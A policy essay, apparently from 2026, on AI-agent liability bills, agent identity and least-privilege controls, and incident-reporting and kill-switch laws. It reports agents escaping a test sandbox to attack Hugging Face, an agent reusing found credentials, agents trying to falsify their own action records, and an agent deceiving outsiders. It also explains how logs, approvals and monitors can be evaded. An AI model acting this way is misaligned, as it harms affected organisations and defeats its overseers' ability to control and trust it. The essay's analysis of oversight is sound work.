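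But vague negligence rules are also hard to insure against, because nobody knows what a jury will call reasonable. An insurer that does offer cover has a strong reason to check a customer's sandbox before selling the policy. In its *AI Liability Report* (2025), the advocacy group ARI recommends more research on combining approaches to liability. One possible combination is strict liability up to a fixed sum that insurers can price, with negligence above it. That would make claims over small intrusions easy to settle and leave the largest claims to a fuller trial.

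### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced an older bill in September 2025, mainly with chatbots and children in mind. In Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a faulty toy car. Parents can take the manufacturer to court if the toy hurts their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. The text of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines an AI system as a product and gives a claimant four ways to win against its developer:

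- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, and this caused the harm.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
- The system did not live up to an express promise by the developer, and this caused the harm.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, and the defect caused the harm.

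Under the bill, a developer is strictly liable for a dangerous defect, even if it "exercised all possible care" and even if the claimant never bought anything from it. To show that a design was careless, the claimant normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. A court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident, which would help claimants who can't inspect the model. Financial loss, which is often hard to recover in negligence cases, counts as harm.

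However, the bill has two large gaps when applied to the intrusions of 2026. Design claims and claims about dangerous defects both depend on the product's condition when it was sold or distributed. The unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never reached a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol had, but OpenAI tested it with reduced safeguards, so a claimant would have to show that the model was already defective in the form customers bought.

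The other gap is that the bill does not give companies the right to sue. It gives that right to the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, although it refers repeatedly to harm to businesses and defines a "person" to include a corporation. Hugging Face could not bring a case itself. The drafters could fix this with a few words, and would need to if they wanted the bill to cover intrusions as well as chatbots.

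Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. However, the bill does not prescribe particular steps for developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. State law already imposes a duty of reasonable care, so most of the new burden would come from strict liability for defects.

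The bill places less liability on operators, which it calls deployers. An operator is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. Otherwise, a court must usually dismiss the operator from the case when the developer is present and able to pay. This largely answers the worry that small firms would pay for faults they could not detect.

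Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, and then cannot monitor or stop it. Users can also remove the safety limits. The AI LEAD Act frees the original developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, and treats whoever made the modification as a developer. But if the original developer cannot be brought to court, the operator may have to pay everything the developer would have owed. A small business that runs a free model from a foreign laboratory could owe damages for a defect it did not create. It would have a right to recover the money from the laboratory, but that right would probably be worth very little.

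That rule protects the victim and gives businesses a reason to prefer developers that can pay, but it might also drive small firms away from open models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, which they say strengthen defence and transparency. A liability rule is less drastic than a ban, but it could have a similar effect on a hobbyist or a small charity.

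### The European Union

The European Union has already extended strict liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet. It therefore settles whether AI systems are products, a question the AI LEAD Act addresses in the United States.

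A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A court assessing this can consider the product's ability to learn after release and its cybersecurity. The court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows they are likely.

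These presumptions would help someone harmed by an agent, but only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A company that pays investigators to clean up after an agent would recover nothing under the directive. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for it.

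A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may limit this defence. European strict liability is therefore less strict than the AI LEAD Act's, under which a developer can be liable for a dangerous defect even after taking all possible care. Like the American bill, the directive concentrates on products that have reached the market and is poorly suited to an internal test.

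In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped businesses more. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Both companies and individuals could have used these rules. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. A European company with a damaged database now has to rely on its contracts and on national fault law, which varies by country.

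### An example: the late delivery

The architecture practice whose agent dealt with the failed invoice could get into similar trouble with a supplier. The office manager asks the agent to find out why an order of cladding samples is late. The supplier's customer portal shows only that the order is in progress. The agent finds a supplier employee's login in an old email thread and uses it to enter the ordering system. It moves the practice's samples to the front of the queue, which delays another customer's delivery. The supplier spends $80,000 on investigators, new credentials and an apology to that customer. The agent hasn't hurt anyone or damaged any physical property.

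| Regime | What the supplier would need to prove | Who probably bears the $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US law | Breach of its contract with the practice, or negligence by the practice or the developer | The practice, if the contract covers it; otherwise often the supplier |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless deployment by the practice, or missing safeguards and knowledge (actual or expected) by the developer | The developer, if its safeguards were inadequate; otherwise the supplier |
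| CLAIM Act draft | That the developer's agent caused the loss | The developer |
| AI LEAD Act | No claim, because the supplier is a company | The supplier |
| Revised EU directive | No claim, for the same reason | The supplier, unless its contract or national fault law helps |

The supplier has a contract with the practice but not with the developer. The other customer has no contract with either, and would find it hardest to recover anything if the delay had cost it money.

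The CLAIM Act draft gives the supplier the clearest route to payment, but it also makes the developer pay for a mistake the practice helped make by not keeping old email threads away from the agent. Letting the developer recover part of the money from a careless operator would preserve the operator's reason to limit the agent's access. The AI LEAD Act divides responsibility this way when both are at fault, but its definition of an operator's fault is too narrow to include carelessness with access.

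Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the two sides would probably argue over what counts as the ability to hack. Typing in a password found in an email takes so little skill that nearly any agent can do it. If that counts as hacking, every developer knows its agents can hack, and the case depends entirely on the safeguards. A developer that had trained its agent to use only the credentials its user provides would have a good defence. The manager's conduct looks careless at most, so the practice would probably escape liability under the act.

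### Where the bills stand

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. The AI LEAD Act is S.2937, according to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* (Stone, 2025). Reports differ on whether the AI Agent Accountability Act was formally introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says it was, while LaCasse and Roll Call describe plans to introduce it. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a draft.

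Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it starts over with a new number and new committee proceedings.

A delay would not necessarily protect developers from civil claims over the intrusions of 2026. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, and a new version could keep that clause. But the US Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime at the time, so any new criminal offence in the AI Agent Accountability Act could apply only to intrusions after the Act became law.

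## The view that agents need identities, limited permissions and logs

The prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful, but it pays them only after an intrusion. Other proposals apply before and while an agent acts. Their supporters want every agent to have its own identity, access to little more than its task requires, and a log of its actions that it cannot alter.

Supporters of this view start from the claim that many organisations don't know which agents they have. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, made this claim central to their Stop Rogue AI Act. According to a release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems, who built them or what they can reach. An employee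 may have started one, or a vendor may have built one into a product. The release cites no survey to support "most", but the claim is plausible because an agent that works through an employee's account looks like the employee in the records.

### An identity for each agent

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, two of the institute's identity specialists write that people commonly give their own passwords to agents. If the architecture practice's agent signs in with the office manager's password and changes the invoice, the log shows that the manager changed it. The practice also can't block the agent without blocking the manager.

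The remedy is to give the agent its own account and proof of identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a pair of cryptographic keys for each agent. In a typical arrangement, the agent's software keeps one key private and the server holds the matching public key. When the agent connects, the server sends a random number, the agent's software signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature. Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse the signature, because the server sends a different number next time. The operator lists each agent's public key and role in a registry, and the servers refuse any key not listed.

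The agent's identity also has to be traceable to a person. Many websites already use a standard called OAuth, which lets someone give an app access to, say, a calendar without sharing their password. NIST thinks the same method would suit many agents. The log would then show that the manager's agent changed the invoice, and the manager could withdraw the agent's access at any time.

This works best inside one organisation that controls both the agent and the systems it uses. A shop or a bank has little control over its customers' agents, and NIST concedes that such businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes sign-in standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. An identity also helps only when the agent presents it,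 and an agent that signed in with the hotel employee's old login would not present its own.

### Narrow and expiring credentials

The quickest way to connect an agent to an online service is to give it an API key, a string of characters that programs use like a password. The key usually gives access to everything the service offers and may stay valid for years. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

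A short-lived token is safer. Suppose the agent needs to correct the hotel group's invoice. It requests access from an authorisation server, which checks the agent's identity and the practice's rules, then issues a token that allows changes to that one record for ten minutes. The billing program checks the token whenever the agent makes a request. A thief who finds the token the next day cannot use it. The server can also tie the token to the agent's private key, so that a copy is useless even within the ten minutes.

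It also matters when permissions are checked. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation grants a customer support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can then reach sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend having a central service decide on each request separately, forbidding agents to change their own privileges, and setting an expiry time on any authority that one agent passes to another.

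But someone has to decide what the task needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how an operator can apply least privilege to an agent whose actions it can't fully predict, but they don't answer the question. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited rights may still gain more by exploiting a flaw or picking up an abandoned credential. Limiting the access an operator gives its agent doesn't secure passwords that other people have left exposed.

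### Human approval

An approval rule works only if the software around the model enforces it. The agent prepares an action, and the software shows a person what will happen and waits for their approval before running it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest such checkpoints for resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range of human oversight. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. In a looser one, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can take over at any moment. In a still looser one, the agent asks only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. In the loosest, it never asks, though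 someone may audit its work later. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale.

A common objection is that people click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which a criminal sends a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks for permission too often can lead people to approve requests in the same way, without any attacker. The log then records consent even though the user did not really consider the request, which makes it harder to establish later who was responsible.

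A "flight plan", a list of intended actions that the user approves before the agent starts, can reduce the number of prompts. In the invoice example, the plan could include visiting the hotel group's website with the practice's own login. It would not include the hotel employee's login, so the software could stop the agent from using it.

IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who has approved 400 requests in a row, each within two seconds, probably isn't checking them. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be making few requests that ought to be refused. An operator could test whether the reviewer is paying attention by occasionally inserting a request that ought to be refused.

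### Inventories and logs

An inventory lists each agent with its owner, its credentials and the systems it can reach. Because an inventory covers only registered agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running. An organisation can look for unregistered agents in newly issued keys, installed software and network traffic to companies that sell models.

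A log is useful as evidence only if the agent can't edit it. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both. To prevent this, the operator can keep the logs on a separate system where the agent has no write access, and require human approval to delete them. Another common method makes tampering visible. Each entry includes a short digest computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the match with everything that follows. These measures matter more now that Wijk and colleagues have found OpenAI's agents experimenting with ways to falsify their own records.

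Agents' logs are also long and repetitive, and the agencies admit this makes it hard to pick out what matters. Unless someone checks the logs during an intrusion, they can only help explain it afterwards. The agencies want automated monitoring that pauses an agent, or cuts its permissions, when it departs from its usual behaviour. They also suggest comparing an agent's reports with the records of the systems around it.

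A good log would help victims too. In the example of the late delivery, the supplier could use the practice's log to find out in an afternoon whose agent entered its ordering system, provided it knew whom to ask for the log.

### The NIST initiative

In the United States, NIST is mainly responsible for turning these ideas into standards, but it cannot impose them. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols that let agents and services communicate, and research on agent security and identity. The guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

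The paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month, proposes that NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, build working examples from commercial products in its laboratories and publish a guide that other organisations can copy. The project could cover agents that help office staff, agents that analyse security data and agents that write and deploy software. Booth and colleagues consider existing standards first, including OAuth, and ask where they need to change.

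Booth and colleagues exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the initial effort, because an organisation has more control over its own agents and can see more of what they do. That is a sensible place to start. But OpenAI's agents were external and untrusted from Hugging Face's point of view, as were the agents in the other break-ins of 2026 for the organisations they broke into, so the first guide will mostly help organisations keep their own agents from straying.

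The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's four contributors. So far the centre has published only the blog post, a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "potential" in November, with a request for more comments. The page has replaced "AI" with "SI", in line with the president's order on terminology.

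### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 9 September would give NIST one year from enactment to publish standards for deploying agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory. They would also explain how to verify who built and operates an agent without relying on the vendor's word, how to detect prompt injection and data theft, and how to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

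Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill puts more pressure on the federal government and its suppliers. Axios writes that it would push contractors bidding for new work to meet the standards, while Gottheimer's office says it "requires" both contractors and agencies to do so. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would help ensure that civilian agencies apply them. A developer that sells to the government might therefore have to comply, but the standards concern agents working in an organisation's systems, and it is unclear whether they would apply to a security test in a developer's own laboratory.

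The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which could all sell more products if it passed. Infoblox sells tools for managing the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Its chief legal officer, Wei Chen, praised the bill for promoting agent-discovery methods built on that system. Chen's argument is still fair, since an open standard based on existing infrastructure would keep agencies from depending on one vendor's platform.

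Axios points out that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. If the next Congress passed the same text in mid-2027, NIST's standards could arrive as late as mid-2028.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes firmer rules for agents that shop, post or manage accounts for consumers. He introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). He had released a draft in June, before the attack. The bill is largely about competition. It would require online services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to admit their users' agents through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as the users themselves. Discussing the June draft, Ellen Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, says she thinks truly independent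 agents could counter the power of large platforms by finding people better deals and helping them get past manipulative designs.

In return, vendors of agents would take on duties to their users. The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require a vendor to register with the FTC before its agents use the interface. An agent would have to safeguard the user's data and keep real-time records that the user can see. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The FTC could remove a vendor from the register for breaking these rules, and the user could withdraw the agent's authority using a method that also notifies the platform.

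The draft bill is looser than the press reports, which describe independent bodies vetting the vendors. The FTC "may" recognise certification bodies, and it may also let vendors register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or a certifier must then evaluate the registration within 180 days, but the text does not clearly require the vendor to wait for the result. A certified vendor is presumed to comply, though the FTC can rebut that presumption. A certifier may not belong to a single vendor or platform or earn most of its revenue from one, but it could earn all its revenue from five of them.

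The bill also does little for affected organisations. It requires an agent to avoid foreseeable harm to its user but, apart from a general duty of ordinary care, sets no equivalent duty towards anyone else. It leaves harm to businesses to an interagency group, which would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. The hotel group's supplier website would in any case be far too small to count as a large platform.

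Forced access might also widen the platforms' attack surface, though the firm considers this an open question. A new interface gives attackers another target, and a compromised agent vendor could have access to millions of accounts. But a separate interface with limited, revocable credentials is safer than having customers hand over their passwords. Platforms could set security standards and refuse agents that don't meet them, though they would have to report each refusal to the FTC and, in the draft, give the vendor 14 days to fix the problem. The effect on security depends largely on whether agents would use the new interface. The bill does not cover agents that operate a user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does on Amazon, so that route would remain open.

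A separate proposal covers developers' own tests. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a Secure AI Development Act that would create a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment.

### Guidance in other countries

The joint advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most cautious of the official documents. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The architecture practice would have had trouble following it, because invoices and client logins are sensitive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to write the advice, and the British government also has a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI systems in general.

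Singapore expects businesses to use agents more widely and focuses on how to set them up. Its government launched the first version of IMDA's framework in January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. A revised version followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it may decide to do it. An agent that can only read a database is fairly safe even when it works alone. IMDA also warns that an agent operating a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them, which makes a list of approved tools a much weaker limit.

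According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a case study in the revised version of Singapore's framework sorts actions into tiers, and the agent may not take those in the highest tier, such as changing permissions. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

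The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. Its strictest rules for AI systems depend mainly on what the system is used for. An AI system that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. It must record events automatically, allow a human to oversee and stop it, and resist tampering. These duties resemble the controls described above, but an agent that corrects invoices would normally fall outside them, even if it holds many passwords. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, however the models are used.

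Three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a policy document specifically for AI agents on 8 May, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. It distinguishes decisions that only a human may take, decisions that an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take by itself, according to the security blog AppSec Adventures (2026). High-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the document also sets a target of 70 per cent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, so the Chinese government evidently does not see mandatory rules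 for some agents as an obstacle to rapid adoption.

### Whether organisations would follow voluntary standards

Another standards document may not change how organisations secure their agents. NIST describes shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access as problems that have troubled identity systems for decades, and notes that many of the standards needed to fix them already exist. Organisations skip these standards in their hurry to get agents working. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs welcomed NIST's programme but warned that "standards alone will not prevent abuse". He wants organisations to keep testing how their agents behave under attack.

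Companies can come under pressure to follow standards that are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) observes that NIST's frameworks often become part of purchasing requirements and of what supervisors expect of banks. Courts can also treat a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care. If NIST published a clear rule against shared agent credentials, a company that ignored it would have a harder time defending a negligence suit. This pressure works best where customers, supervisors or plaintiffs can question a company's practices, and does little when a small business installs an agent without such scrutiny.

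For such users, the product's defaults matter more than any guide. The office manager at the architecture practice will never set up an authorisation server. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy one. Requiring vendors to ship agents with their own identities, expiring credentials and protected logs would reach far more people than requiring every customer to configure them, and regulators would have fewer companies to check.

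### Costs for small firms

Rules for vendors could also strengthen the largest ones, which already employ lawyers and security engineers. One aim of the AI AGENT Act is to avoid "a market dominated by a few major players", according to a summary of the bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Yet the bill would still require start-ups to register with the FTC, keep real-time records and meet the security standards of each platform they connect to. Certification would be optional, but large vendors would probably obtain it, and customers might come to expect it.

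Some provisions of the draft soften this. Registration by self-attestation would be cheap. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine, so a vendor with few customers would generally face a smaller one. Vendors could also ask the FTC to review a platform's access fees.

The draft would burden individuals more. It defines a vendor to include a person who runs an agent only for their own use, so a hobbyist who wrote a program to reorder groceries would have to register with a federal agency before the program could use the new interface. The hobbyist could instead give the program a password and let it use the ordinary website, which is the practice NIST is trying to end. Exempting personal agents that use standard, limited credentials would avoid this, and the FTC would lose little, since such an agent can reach only its owner's accounts through the interface.

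## The view that governments need incident reports and the power to halt a model

Most of what the public knows about the intrusions of 2026 comes from companies that chose to publish it. Some lawmakers and researchers think developers should have to report such incidents to a government. Some also want a public authority to be able to order a company to restrict or stop a model.

### The case for mandatory reports

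Developers have disclosed incidents unevenly. Anthropic announced what it found in its own transcripts, but Google said nothing until a newspaper asked, and outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the German wikis and RubyGems. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose any of this, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting.

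According to the same summary, existing AI laws don't let governments demand information about anything short of a catastrophe. Alabama, Montana, California and a coalition of 15 other states have therefore used consumer protection laws to question OpenAI, although legislators wrote those laws to deal with companies that cheat their customers. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company wasn't suing because it lacked the resources, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

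In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list questions a government would want answered after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. These include how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to detect the breach and warn the victims. OpenAI later answered many of these questions in its technical report, but a less cooperative company could have withheld the answers.

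### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that require incident reports, but only California's is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the country. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). All three apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

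The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
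- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A single injury is enough if loss of control caused it, so the thresholds are high but a little lower than the summary of the magazine's reporting suggests.

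California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The ordinary report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

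None of these reporting duties requires telling the affected organisation. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised, combined information from them. Even if OpenAI had filed a report in California, Hugging Face might not have learned whose agents had attacked it.

### Why the intrusions probably fell below the threshold

No known intrusion of 2026 injured anyone, so the events that require death or bodily injury do not apply. The attack on Hugging Face resembled one of the listed catastrophic risks, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far too small to qualify. Only the fourth event, deception of the developer, could plausibly apply.

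Arnold and Llerena considered this in July. They thought the exception for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, and thought a materially increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to show.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since then, because Wijk and colleagues found agents trying out ways to falsify records of their own actions. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test deceived outsiders, but the laws cover only deception of the developer. The Institute wouldn't have had to report the case anyway, because only companies that train frontier models have that duty.

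California's legislature had earlier passed a much broader definition in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. A model acting by itself "other than at the request of a user" could qualify, as could a critical failure of technical controls. The later law also began with a broader definition, but amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

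That choice greatly reduces the value of the reports, because a government will usually hear about an event that kills 50 people without a report from the developer. A government could learn from events like the attack on Hugging Face while the damage is still small. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of incidents that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as hacking, or reveal a security failure.

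### Reports of data breaches and exploited flaws

Data breach laws have much lower thresholds for reporting. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses control of personal data must usually notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that American securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a material cyber incident. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares the Illinois law to state breach laws, except that a model's behaviour, rather than the loss of personal data, triggers the duty to report.

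Breach notification laws are a poor substitute for reports from developers, because they put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data. When an agent copies a company's customer records, the company has to report the breach, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The developer has the transcript but generally has no duty to report the intrusion.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the duty had applied in July, it would have fallen on JFrog rather than OpenAI, because JFrog makes the package store through which OpenAI's agents escaped. Even JFrog might not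 have had to report, because the act covers exploitation by a "malicious actor", and it is doubtful whether an agent cheating on a test is one.

The staged deadlines would suit AI incidents because a developer dealing with an intrusion can send a two-line warning without taking staff away from stopping it. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar arrangement for cases where a full report would interfere with the response.

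### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has drafted a federal bill with a much lower threshold. The 23 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky to report within seven days. Reportable activity includes a model's attempts to circumvent safeguards or to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges", and near misses, in which only luck or a third party prevented a serious risk to national security or public safety.

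The draft excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in use. OpenAI would have had trouble relying on this exclusion because its test wasn't designed to make agents attack Hugging Face and one of the two models was already on sale.

The Commerce Department could investigate by demanding records and testimony, and could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

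### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They cited the attack on Hugging Face when they announced the bill on 23 July, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the posted draft is older. It is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

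The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer AI systems to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

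A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident can be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve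 the model's weights and records, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Even the lower maximum is more than the roughly $1.4 million a day in revenue that the smallest covered company would earn from its models.

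Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the government already shuts down models but does it badly. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive because it thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were inadequate, and the models went offline. Lieu calls this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument". A law written for the purpose could at least set thresholds, offer milder options and provide for appeals.

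However, the draft might not cover the intrusions that Lieu cites, because it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and most of the known intrusions began in security tests. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so an agent that enters another company's servers has arguably left the test. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a developer would surely rely on that phrase. The sponsors could fix this by counting any unauthorised effect on an outside system, however it began.

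| Law or draft | Time to report | Recipient | Hugging Face attack covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
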